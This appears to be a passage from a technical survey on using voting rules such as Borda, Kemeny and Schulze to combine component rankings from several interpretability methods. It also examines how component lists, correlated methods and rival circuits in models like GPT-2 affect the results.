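Borda's rule needs only addition and sorting, while Kemeny's rule has to search among the m! possible rankings of m heads. That is 3.6 million rankings for ten heads and about 10²⁴⁹ for the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model. Caragiannis and colleagues note that finding the best ranking is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the problem remains hard with just four ballots, so having only a few interpretability methods doesn't help much.

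Young gives an exact formulation that standard optimisation software can handle for moderate numbers of components. It has a variable x_ij for each ordered pair, equal to 1 if the result ranks i above j and 0 if not, and a weight w_ij for the number of ballots that rank i above j. The software maximises the sum of w_ij x_ij, subject to

x_ij + x_ji = 1 and x_ij + x_jk + x_ki ≤ 2.

The second constraint rules out cycles. With 1,000 components there are about 332 million such constraints, which is too many to write out in full, but software can instead add them as it finds cycles.

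Many cases are easier than this suggests. If the majorities form no cycle, sorting by majority gives Kemeny's ranking. If every component in one group beats every component outside it, Kemeny's rule places the whole group first, and a computer can order the two parts separately. In an example of Young's with six options, each of three options beats each of the other three, so a computer can search through six rankings twice instead of searching through 720.

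When large cycles remain, an analyst can use an approximation.

- *Use the best ballot.* The ballot with the fewest disagreements with the others has at most twice as many as Kemeny's ranking. If T is Kemeny's total for n ballots, some ballot is within T/n of Kemeny's ranking. Going from that ballot to each of the others by way of Kemeny's ranking costs at most n × T/n + T = 2T altogether.
- *Start with Borda and swap neighbours.* Whenever a majority disagrees with the order of two neighbours, swap them. For the five ballots, this turns B A C into A B C after one swap. The final ranking respects every majority between neighbours, but may still have more disagreements than Kemeny's.
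- *Eliminate the lowest Borda score repeatedly.* Goto and Nakada study this procedure, known as Baldwin's rule, which always puts a majority winner first. For the five ballots it removes C, and A then beats B by three to two.

Caragiannis and colleagues also cite an efficient algorithm by Braverman and Mossel that finds Kemeny's ranking with high probability when the ballots come from the Mallows model. This guarantee is less useful for interpretability methods, whose ballots may not follow that model.

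### How many ballots each rule needs

The accuracy of Kemeny's ranking depends on the ballots, even when the ranking is computed exactly. Caragiannis and colleagues asked how many independent ballots from the Mallows model each rule needs to recover the complete true ranking with a given probability. They proved that no rule needs fewer than Kemeny's rule with ties broken at random.

For Kemeny's rule, the number of ballots needed grows with the logarithm of the number of components, so each tenfold increase in components adds roughly the same number of ballots. This also holds for the Schulze method and any other rule that follows the majorities whenever they form a complete ranking.

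For Borda's rule, the researchers proved that a number of ballots proportional to m² × ln(m/ε) is enough, where ε is the acceptable chance of error. This is an upper limit, so Borda's rule may need fewer. Their formula also covers reciprocal rank fusion, but the limit is much higher because the gaps in score between neighbouring places are so unequal. With k = 60 and 1,000 components, the largest gap is nearly 300 times the smallest, and the limit grows with the square of that ratio.

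Plurality does far worse because the number of ballots it needs grows exponentially with the number of components. In the Mallows model, each component is φ times as likely to come first as the one above it in the true ranking. With p = 0.6 and many components, the one in 20th place comes first on only about one ballot in 6,650. Plurality cannot order components that never come first.

These results are discouraging for an analyst with five methods and 1,000 components. If p = 0.6 and the analyst wants to be 95% sure of the whole ranking, an inequality in the paper's proof implies that every rule needs at least 25 ballots, and the actual requirement is above 300. Kemeny's ranking can be correct only if the majority is right about every pair of neighbours in the true ranking. These include 500 non-overlapping pairs, on which errors are independent in the Mallows model. Even with 301 ballots,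 the majority would be right about all 500 only about 89% of the time. With five ballots and p = 0.9, that falls to about 1.4%.

In another respect, the Mallows model is far too optimistic. Starting again after every cycle removes nearly all large errors, so with 1,000 components and p = 0.6, a typical ballot disagrees with the truth on only about 2,000 of the 499,500 pairs. Any two ballots would therefore be almost identical, but the truth probe and the gradient that Tiwari and colleagues compared had a rank correlation of only 0.10. Either real methods are much noisier than the model allows, or, as in that case, they don't rank the same thing. The ballot counts are therefore more useful for comparing rules than for planning an audit.

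Most users don't need a complete ranking. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed mainly wanted the top five to ten features, and a few ballots can help identify those. If five independent methods rank all the irrelevant components at random, the chance that any of nearly 1,000 such components reaches the top ten on three or more ballots is only about 1%. But if three of the five methods are variants of one technique, a single quirk of that technique could put an irrelevant component in the top ten on all three.

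### When methods share their errors

The likelihood calculation multiplies the ballots' probabilities, which is valid only if the methods err independently. Suppose the three methods that rank A B C are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad at two noise levels. An analyst might reasonably count them as one vote, and might find that the other two methods are also closely related.

| Votes for A B C | Votes for B C A | Kemeny | Borda |
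|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | A B C | B A C |
| 1 | 2 | B C A | B first, A and C tied |
| 1 | 1 | A B C, B A C and B C A tied | B A C |

Counting the variants once moves A from first place to last under Kemeny's rule. Borda's winner stays the same in this example, but it can change in others. If the two dissenting methods ranked B A C instead, counting the variants once would change the winner from A to B under both rules.

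Variants are rarely exact copies, so the right weight for each is usually somewhere between one third of a vote and a full vote. In the example, Kemeny's rule returns A B C if each variant counts for more than two thirds of a vote, and B C A if it counts for less. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough guide to the weight. If the errors of n equally accurate methods have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces error about as much as averaging

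n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent methods. For three variants, this is above 2 only if ρ is below 0.25, so even a modest correlation is enough to reverse the ranking.

The correlation between errors is harder to measure than agreement between ballots, because accurate methods can agree simply by both being right. Two methods that are each right about 90% of pairs agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent, while two that are right about 60% agree on only 52%. If two methods agree on 90% of pairs, the correlation between their errors is about 0.44 at 90% accuracy and 0.79 at 60% accuracy. An analyst therefore needs some cases with a known answer, such as a model with a built-in circuit, to tell whether methods agree because they make the same mistakes or because they are both right.

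The problem already arises in Feldhus and colleagues' comparison of two closely related gradient-based circuit methods with automatic circuit discovery. If each method had one vote, the two gradient-based methods would win every comparison on which they agreed. That outcome could be correct, but their agreement is weak evidence for it because any error in the shared gradient calculation affects both votes.

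*Ranked Voting on Social Networks* (Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, 2015) studies which rules can cope with correlated votes. In its model, each pair of connected voters has a conversation that produces a noisy estimate of every candidate's quality. Each voter averages the estimates from their own conversations and ranks the candidates. Two connected voters share an estimate, so their ballots are correlated. The closest equivalent in interpretability would be two methods that use the same set of prompts or the same gradient calculation.

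If the estimates are equally noisy for all candidates and no voter's estimates depend too heavily on one conversation, both Borda's and Kemeny's rules recover the true ranking as the number of voters grows. If some candidates are harder to judge than others, Borda's rule can fail, but Kemeny's and other rules that follow the majorities still succeed. Suppose a head's true effect is slightly larger than a rival's, but its scores vary so much that it comes first on 60% of ballots and last on 40%, while the rival always comes first or second. The majority correctly ranks the head above its rival, but Borda's rule puts the rival first because the head gets so few points from the ballots that rank it last.

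This is a good reason to prefer Kemeny's rule when scores for some components are much noisier than for others. But the guarantee applies to very large numbers of voters, not to five methods. It also requires most voters to rank each pair correctly, so a backup head that most methods miss would rank too low under Kemeny's rule as well.

Procaccia and colleagues show that no reasonable rule that treats all voters alike can handle outright copying. If everyone else copies one central voter's initial opinion, their ballots all contain the same mistakes, so collecting more of them doesn't help. The rule has to use information about who copied whom. Researchers have some of this information for interpretability methods, because they know which methods use gradients, which ones patch components, and which prompts the methods share.

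An analyst can combine the methods within each family first and then combine the families' ballots. This stops a large family from winning just because it has more methods, but it makes the result depend on how the analyst groups the methods. For example, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients both use gradients, yet they gave very different results on the COMPAS data. A family's combined ballot also deserves somewhat more weight than a single member's ballot if averaging removes some random error.

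Weights can also reflect accuracy, and modest differences in accuracy can change the ranking as easily as duplication can. Young notes that the log-odds weights for choosing between two options also apply to Kemeny's rule, so each method's disagreements count in proportion to log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the method's accuracy. If the three A B C methods are independent and right 60% of the time, their combined weight is 3 × 0.405 ≈ 1.22. If the other two are right 70% of the time, theirs is 2 × 0.847 ≈ 1.69, and the result is B C A.

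Analysts seldom know the accuracies or correlations well enough to choose one set of weights. They can instead apply the rule with every plausible grouping and weighting, and report only the comparisons that never change. For the five ballots, the only such comparison is B above C, on which all five methods agree.

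## How adding or removing components changes the result

The calculations so far take the list of components as given, but the analyst has to choose it. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) counts 156 candidates in GPT-2 Small if each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks (sublayers that process each position separately) is one candidate. It also describes the same circuits by their connections, or by their connections together with the "channels" they use, and each description gives a different list. *CircuitKIT* has a setting that switches from scoring whole heads to scoring every channel inside them. Automatic circuit discovery doesn't support the finer setting, so a panel that includes this method has to rank whole components.

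Learned features make the list even more arbitrary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares autoencoders of different sizes and concludes that the choice of size is subjective. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one autoencoder for each of 26 layers, which gives 425,984 candidate features, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 have a nonzero score on any one example. The top 1% therefore contains about 4,260 features if the analyst counts every candidate, but between 107 and 311 if the analyst counts only those with nonzero scores.

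### Reversals under Borda and Kemeny

In the five ballots used earlier, three methods rank the components A B C and two rank them B C A. Borda's rule puts B first, with 7 points to A's 6. If the analyst drops C, perhaps because it belongs to a layer outside the study, three ballots rank A above B and two rank B above A. A then wins by 3 points to 2, although no method's ranking of A relative to B has changed.

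This happens because C sits between B and A on the two dissenting ballots, which doubles B's advantage there. If those ballots had k components between B and A, A's lead in points would be 3 − 2(1 + k) = 1 − 2k. A leads by 1 when k = 0 but trails by 199 when k = 100. Larger majorities can also lose. If four methods put A directly above B, and a fifth puts B above A with four components between them, B finishes one point ahead of A.

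Kemeny's rule ranks A above B in the five-ballot example with or without C, but it can reverse on other ballots.

| Number of methods | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 2. Kemeny's rule ranks them B, C, A, which has 8 disagreements with the ballots, while the next-best rankings have 10. Removing C puts A above B, because only the 4 to 3 majority for A remains. The Schulze method gives the same results.

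Every voting rule that follows the majority between two components will sometimes reverse their order when a third is removed. If the majorities among three components form a cycle, any strict ranking must place at least one pair against its majority. Removing the third component then reverses that pair, because the rule follows the majority when only two remain. Maskin points out that almost all common voting rules reduce to majority rule when only two candidates remain. Switching to another of these rules can therefore change when reversals happen, but it can't eliminate them.

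Lehtinen noted that Arrow's independence condition doesn't directly cover dropping a component. Maskin connects the condition to this case by treating an absent candidate as one that every voter ranks last. This works for both Borda's and Kemeny's rules. Under Borda's rule, a component ranked last on every ballot gives each of the others one extra point per ballot, so their order stays the same. Under Kemeny's rule, the component goes last without affecting the rest.

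### What each rule guarantees

Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker condition called local independence. If an analyst drops some components and the remaining ones were consecutive in the combined ranking, their order stays the same, barring ties. Otherwise, another order of the remaining components would have fewer disagreements with the ballots. Using that order in the full ranking would also reduce the total number of disagreements, because comparisons with the dropped components would stay the same, so the original ranking could not have been Kemeny's.

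In the seven-ballot example, the result is B C A, and the remaining components keep their order if the analyst drops B from the top or A from the bottom, but not if the analyst drops C from the middle. Borda's rule fails the condition in the five-ballot example because dropping C, which comes last in the result, swaps A and B.

Young proved that Kemeny's rule is the only one that satisfies local independence, treats all methods alike and all components alike, respects unanimous comparisons, and is consistent in Young and Levenglick's sense. Because of local independence, if an analyst applies the rule to 144 heads and publishes the top ten, applying it to those ten alone would give the same order. The order may change if the analyst chooses the shortlist in some other way.

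Maskin defends Borda's rule by arguing that Arrow's condition is too strict. In the earlier example, moving C below A on the two B C A ballots reverses Borda's order of A and B, which Arrow's condition forbids. But C's position is evidence of how strongly the two methods behind those ballots favour B over A.

The argument assumes that, before seeing the ballots, an observer has no reason to treat the candidates' scores differently. For any three scores, A and B are further apart if they are the highest and lowest than if one of them is in the middle. If the scores are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average gap between A and B is 0.5 when C lies between them and 0.25 when it doesn't.

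The modified condition lets the combined order of candidates x and y depend only on how each ballot orders them and how many other candidates it places between them. Maskin proves that Borda's rule is the only rule that meets this condition, gives a result for every profile, treats voters alike and candidates alike, and has three further properties.

- Raising x relative to y on a ballot never hurts x, and it breaks a tie in x's favour.
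- If separate groups of ballots all give the same strict ranking, the candidate at its top also comes first when someone pools the groups.
- As the share of each kind of ballot changes gradually, two candidates pass through a tie before their order reverses.

This proof uses an infinite population of voters. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for a finite number of voters. The case for Borda's rule is weaker with exactly three candidates, because *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs very different rules that meet the modified condition and other sensible criteria. Maskin describes one of Gendler's rules that has every property except the one about pooling groups.

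Kemeny's rule violates the modified condition. Suppose the two methods in the seven-ballot example that ranked C A B change to A B C. Only C moves, and A stays directly above B on both ballots. Kemeny's result nevertheless changes from B C A to A B C, which moves A from below B to above it, while Borda's rule keeps B two points ahead of A. Borda's guarantee applies to components that never fall between the two being compared, but in a long list many components do.

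Under Borda's rule, removing losing candidates can also change the winner. *Arrow's single peaked domains, richness, and domains for plurality* (2024) discusses Nash's condition that the winner must still win after other candidates drop out. Borda's rule can guarantee this only if no more than two candidates ever come first on a ballot. Even that restriction isn't enough, because only A and B come first in the five-ballot example, yet the winner can still lose after other candidates drop out.

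### Which argument suits an arbitrary list

Whether Maskin's argument carries over to interpretability depends on what the components between A and B represent. If C is one attention head, its position between them is some evidence of a large gap. Suppose the analyst replaces C with its 64 channels, and all 64 stay between B and A on the two dissenting ballots. A's deficit under Borda's rule grows from 1 point to 127, but the evidence of a large gap barely increases, because channels from one head are likely to have related scores. The channels also violate the assumption that the observer has no reason to treat the candidates differently.

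A second difference from elections is that interpretability methods already produce scores, and researchers can test many of those scores by patching. Maskin infers strength of preference from rankings partly because voters may exaggerate and no experiment can verify how strongly they prefer one candidate to another. For interpretability methods, counting the components ranked between two others is a poor substitute for comparing their scores.

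Local independence is therefore the better guarantee for a list that the analyst could have drawn up differently. But splitting a component can still change the result of Kemeny's rule. In the seven-ballot example, the rule puts B first. If A is replaced with four copies that stay side by side on every ballot, the rule puts C first, followed by the four copies, and B last. Overruling the narrow majority for A over B added one disagreement before the split, but adds four after it. Overruling the majority for B over C still adds only three, so the rule does that instead.

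Under Borda's rule, splitting a losing component in two can even make one of its parts win. In the five-ballot example, B beats A. If A is split into A₁ and A₂, so that three methods rank A₁ A₂ B C and two rank B C A₁ A₂, then A₁ wins with 11 points to B's 9.

Voting theorists call such copies clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a set of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. Under Nicolaus Tideman's *independence of clones* condition, removing one clone must not change which outsider wins or whether any of the clones wins. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) lists three rules that satisfy it: the Schulze method, instant runoff voting (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places) and Ranked Pairs (which accepts majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would create a cycle). The Schulze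 method still puts B first after A becomes four copies, because copying doesn't change the strength of any chain of majorities.

Delemazure proves that with four or more candidates, none of the three rules keeps the guarantee for imperfect copies, even if only a small share of ballots separates them. In real data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and jury-style deliberations, though, removing one of two candidates changed the winner less often the closer the two were to being clones, especially under the three clone-independent rules.

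*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes a standard better suited to imperfect copies. It requires the result to change very little when the copies are similar enough. The standard comes from research on training language models with human preferences, where the usual way of learning rewards resembles Borda's rule and does not meet this standard.

### Measured effects of splitting and duplication

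Duplicate components in a network often don't rank next to each other. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that 26.1% of the ten most dominant features in standard sparse autoencoders belonged to redundant pairs, as did 20.5% of the top hundred. It also describes how an autoencoder can split a concept such as colour into several features, each active in a different context. When colour matters to the model's computation, only one of these features fires and receives the attribution. Among pairs of features with closely aligned directions, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions in the text.

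Suppose colour has an effect of 0.6 on every prompt, and three features each carry it on a different third of the prompts. Each feature averages 0.2, so all three rank below an unsplit rival that averages 0.3. On any one prompt, the active feature scores 0.6 and the other two score zero, which may rank them thousands of places lower. The three features are therefore not clones, and the Schulze method's independence of clones does not protect them.

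A duplicate can also change the scores before anyone combines them. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, work out what happens to SHAP when feature C is an exact copy of B and "absent" means unknown. Write Δ(B) for B's effect alone and Δ(B | A) for its effect once A is known. Without C on the list, B's score is

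½ Δ(B) + ½ Δ(B | A),

and with C on the list, B and C each score

⅓ Δ(B) + ⅙ Δ(B | A).

If A always contributes 4 and B always contributes 6, B ranks first. Adding C, a copy of B, leaves the model's outputs unchanged, but this method now gives B and C 3 each. A stays at 4 and moves to the top of the method's ballot.

Adding the copies' scores together doesn't always recover the original score. Suppose the output rises by 12 only when both A and B are known. SHAP gives each of them 6. If C, a copy of B, is added to the list, A gets 8 and B and C get 2 each, so the two copies together have 4 instead of 6. The analyst has to merge B and C before calculating the scores.

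In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues kept a trained income model fixed and replaced exact ages in census data with 12 age bands. For one person, the size of age's SHAP value fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in importance. In some cases, its rank changed by up to 20 places. Merging White people with either Asian or Black people in one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

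*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) found much smaller effects on rankings. SHAP and LIME explained a fixed model's predictions for 120 people, with age given either exactly or in 3, 5 or 10 bands. SHAP's score for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs in all six conditions. But the median rank correlation between the old and new rankings was above 0.979, and the top three features stayed the same. With 12 features, one feature falling from first to fifth would reduce the correlation to about 0.93, so a fall that large was not typical.

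Neither age experiment changed the number of candidates, so both are only indirect evidence about splitting. Patel avoided splitting by scoring each categorical variable as one feature. The model received 106 columns, and using those as the candidates would have given occupation 15 separate scores.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) gives more direct evidence about splitting a mechanism. Ye trained ten small transformers to sort numbers and looked at components that had large gradients but seemed dispensable when removed alone. Removing one reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together reduced it by 43.8. An ablation ballot would therefore rank each component low and the group high.

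The ratio of 14 that Ye reports compares the joint loss with the loss from a single component. The networks had three or four such attention heads on average, and their separate losses would add up to only about 11 points. The joint loss is still much larger than that sum, but these networks had just 20 components each, and nobody has shown that the gap is as large in language models.

### Two ways to avoid reversals

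Averaging scores prevents reversals if the methods share a fixed scale and a component's score doesn't depend on which others are listed, because the comparison between A and B then uses only their own scores. Many analysts lose this advantage by dividing each score by the method's total, which changes when a component is added or removed.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
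| Method 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Suppose Method 1 scores components A, B and C at 6, 4 and 0, and Method 2 scores them at 1, 2 and 7. If each score is divided by its method's total of 10, the shares average 0.35 for A and 0.30 for B. Removing C reduces Method 2's total to 3, so its shares become 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. The averages are then 0.47 for A and 0.53 for B, which puts B ahead. Adding the original scores instead keeps A ahead of B, 7 to 6, with or without C.

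A suitable fixed scale would be the predicted effect of patching one component, as in the calibration discussed earlier. Patching head A has the same effect whether or not C is on the list. SHAP scores can change when C is added or removed, and so can scores from a search that deletes connections one at a time, because each deletion can affect later measurements.

The other approach is the veto rule described earlier, which reports only unanimous comparisons. In the five-ballot example, it puts B above C and leaves A unranked against both. Adding or removing other components can't change this, as long as the ballots still rank B and C in the same order. The reported comparisons also can't form a cycle, because if every ballot puts x above y and y above z, every ballot puts x above z. Cycles are possible if only four out of five methods have to agree. For example, five ballots that rotate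 the order A B C D E one place at a time produce a cycle of four-to-one majorities.

In *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues developed this approach for sets of models that fit the same data about equally well. They explain the models with one attribution method and keep only the comparisons that all the models agree on. The result is a *partial order*, a ranking that can leave some pairs uncompared.

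In the test case, two features played identical roles in the function that generated the data. Four of the five trained networks scored the second feature higher, and one scored the first higher. Averaging the scores put the second feature ahead by 4.65 to 3.90, and averaging the ranks also put it ahead. But the network that scored the first feature higher had the second-lowest error of the five. The partial order did not rank the two features against each other, but it put both above a third. It omitted a fourth feature, which had no real effect, because that feature's sign differed between networks.

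Laberge and colleagues prove that averaging scores or ranks across models from the set preserves every comparison in the partial order. Borda's and Kemeny's rules also preserve every comparison on which all ballots agree, so reporting only those comparisons is a more cautious version of either rule.

It is harder to decide which methods should have a veto. Laberge and colleagues admit a model if its error is below a threshold, which they choose by checking how many comparisons remain. For a model of house prices, they accepted an extra error of $200. Interpretability methods have no equivalent measure of error except on the few networks whose circuits researchers know. A method that ranks components at random would, on average, eliminate half of the comparisons on which the others agree. Unanimity is also weak evidence when the methods are poor, since five random rankings of 144 heads would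 agree on about 640 of the 10,296 pairs.

### Checking the result on several lists

The simplest check is to drop each component in turn and combine the ballots again. The table shows the results for both examples.

| List | Five ballots, Borda | Five ballots, Kemeny | Seven ballots, Borda or Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | B A C | A B C | B C A |
| Without A | B C | B C | B C |
| Without B | A C | A C | C A |
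| Without C | A B | A B | A B |

For the five ballots, Kemeny's ranking passes every test, while Borda's fails on A and B. For the seven ballots, "B above C" and "C above A" both pass and seem to imply "B above A", but that is the one comparison that fails. An analyst who publishes only the comparisons that pass should therefore also report the cycle.

Longer lists need larger changes too, such as switching from heads to channels or from a shortlist to the full list. For SHAP and similar methods, the analyst must recalculate the scores for each list instead of deleting rows from the old results. It also helps to rerun each method on an unchanged list with new random seeds, as Patel did. For LIME, new seeds changed the rankings more than grouping ages into bands did, so a change as small as the one from banding is weak evidence that the list affected the result.

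To find possible duplicates, the analyst can use Delemazure's measure of how many components the ballots place, on average, between two others. The mean across all pairs of m components is (m − 2)/3, or about 47 for 144 heads. A pair with an average near zero is worth testing with the two counted as one.

This measure will miss features that split a concept between contexts. Researchers often group such features by hand into "supernodes". *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) automates the grouping by comparing the model's activations at the positions where each feature fires most strongly. Features with similar meanings can still have different effects on the output, so the analyst should measure each group's effect by removing all its members together.

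The final test of a circuit should use the same units as the ranking. If the methods ranked connections, keeping every outgoing connection of each selected component tests a much larger circuit than the one selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

The analyst should choose the lists of components before seeing any results, as with the methods and their weights. Hwang and colleagues designed an attack in which a company chooses age bands that make age look unimportant while barely changing the model's predictions. An auditor who sees only the final ranking could not detect the attack.

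## Tests of whether there is one correct circuit to find

Any rule that treats ballots as noisy estimates, such as Kemeny's rule under the Mallows model, assumes one correct ranking. If a network instead contains several circuits that can each produce the same behaviour, more ballots won't settle a conflict between them.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can check every subgraph of a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that treated its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, and fitted the neurons'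 activations. Each circuit had about 536 such interpretations on average.

Choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (each a circuit plus an interpretation) rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

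Some of the variety is only in notation. The researchers also searched in the other direction, starting with formulas for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each step. Two of the formulas that fitted one network, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))", use the same neurons and only swap the meanings of 0 and 1. But the "A or B" step could be in either of two neurons, which is a real difference in location.

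### Two circuits for the Mary-and-John task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in GPT-2 using a method that learns how likely each edge is to stay in the circuit. The method favours circuits that answer correctly, use few edges, and leave the rest of the network unable to do the task. It sets every deleted edge to zero, so the circuit has to work on its own. Chen and colleagues call such a circuit a sheaf.

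After finding one circuit, they searched again with an extra penalty for overlap:

L = L(fidelity) + λₛ L(sparsity) + λ꜀ L(completeness) + λₒ L(overlap).

The overlap term is the sum of the probabilities of keeping each edge from the first circuit, divided by the total number of edges. The λ values set the weight of each term.

The two searches produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges on the Mary-and-John task. Both circuits always scored the right name higher, but they shared only 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, or 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, or 1.9%, so the observed overlap is about twice that but still very small. On eight other datasets, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11% and had accuracies between 91% and 100%.

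Accuracy is a lenient test here because a circuit passes if it gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", even if it gets the size of the preference badly wrong. Chen and colleagues also ran a different search method with two goals. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to get the task right, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. The stricter test therefore narrowed the range of circuits but did not reduce it to one.

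The results also do not establish that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits, as Chen and colleagues suggest. The second circuit works alone, but removing the first circuit from the full network lowers accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remain.

There is also evidence of a common core. Across 20 searches with the overlap penalty, the circuits averaged 929 edges and all shared 11. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly share none, though Chen and colleagues treat the overlap as negligible. Those 11 edges alone reached over 90% accuracy. Three edges, leading from the input through the first MLP block and one head in layer 10 to the output, reached 86.7%.

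The three-edge circuit may work by a shortcut. McDougall and colleagues had shown that this head lowers the scores of words already in the text. The circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head should attend evenly to every word. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the score of "John" more, and the circuit could pass the test without doing what the full model does.

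When Chen and colleagues banned the three core edges, their search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they split the task by whether Mary or John came first, the search did find working circuits without those edges. Whether the core is essential therefore depends on how the analyst defines the task.

They also offer a theorem about why rival circuits exist. It assumes that the effects of edges on the output add up, and that there are two sets of edges with little overlap and almost the same total effect. If the model's preferred answer leads by more than twice the error this introduces, both sets give the same answer. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends mainly on the second assumption. The argument for that assumption is that a large network has so many possible sets of edges that some must have nearly equal totals.

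### Different circuits or different mechanisms

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue the sequence. The researchers used five models and five sets of words, which differed in how common the words were. They ran automatic circuit discovery three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

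In the largest model, circuits from the same set of words overlapped by only 0.39 on average, and circuits from different sets by 0.37. But a circuit from one run was almost exactly as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own. When the researchers copied activations between prompts with common and rare words, the answer followed the copied activation at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. Most of the differences between circuits therefore came from the search, which chose among interchangeable connections.

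This is a problem for the veto rule, which reports only what every method supports. When several edges can do the same job, the rule can remove all of them. In the largest model, the edges found for all five sets of words kept 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding edges found for at least three of the five sets closed at least 99% of the gap.

The researchers also checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules and a cue that determined which one applied. One rule required the model to copy a word from the prompt, and the other required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised pairing. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules used different components, and the researchers' tests found differences in both the circuits and what they did. The negative result for common and rare words is therefore fairly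 convincing, although the tests could miss very small effects and did not cover differences inside components.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without describing it first. Sun and Toneva create variants of each model by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour, then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If the two models use the same algorithm, both outcomes should be equally likely, which gives a score of 1. If a model's own variant is always closer, the score is 0.

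Researchers tested the method on transformers they built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, using six known algorithms. Four sort the list and two count its entries. Scores within the sorting group averaged 0.43, while scores between sorting and counting averaged 0.01. Two sorting algorithms are the same mechanism at one level of detail and different mechanisms at another, so an analyst has to choose the level before deciding whether two circuits conflict. The method compares whole models, but researchers could try adapting it to rival circuits that each run alone.

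### One circuit for two mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to treat two mechanisms as one. Circuit methods usually score each edge on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring edges. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this approach on mixtures of prompts that require different mechanisms. One mixture was half addition problems and half questions about which object was in which box. The table shows the faithfulness of circuits containing the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B, where 1 is a perfect match.

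| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit fails on the other's task, but the circuit from the mixture does well on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit is therefore mostly a combination of the other two, which can't be inferred from its high faithfulness.

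An analyst would probably notice that addition and boxes are different tasks, but two mechanisms within one task are harder to notice. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, which may mean that one mechanism contains the other. In the remaining 7, neither did, which is the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms.

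Edge overlap between two circuits poorly predicted whether they transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits transferred, 0.55 where only one did and 0.45 where neither did.

The researchers propose grouping prompts with similar edge scores before averaging. In the seven clearest pairs, this mostly put the two variants in separate groups. The resulting circuits covered clearly different variants in four of those pairs, compared with two with a random split. For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split. Grouping can suggest that a dataset contains two mechanisms, but it does not yet reliably separate them.

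### Faithfulness as a tie-breaker

When two methods return different circuits, an analyst might choose the more faithful one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this choice selects the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. They used two measures for a circuit S in a model M.

- *Faithfulness*, F(S), is −E[KL(p_M ‖ p_S)], where KL measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the model's. The highest possible value is 0, for a perfect match.
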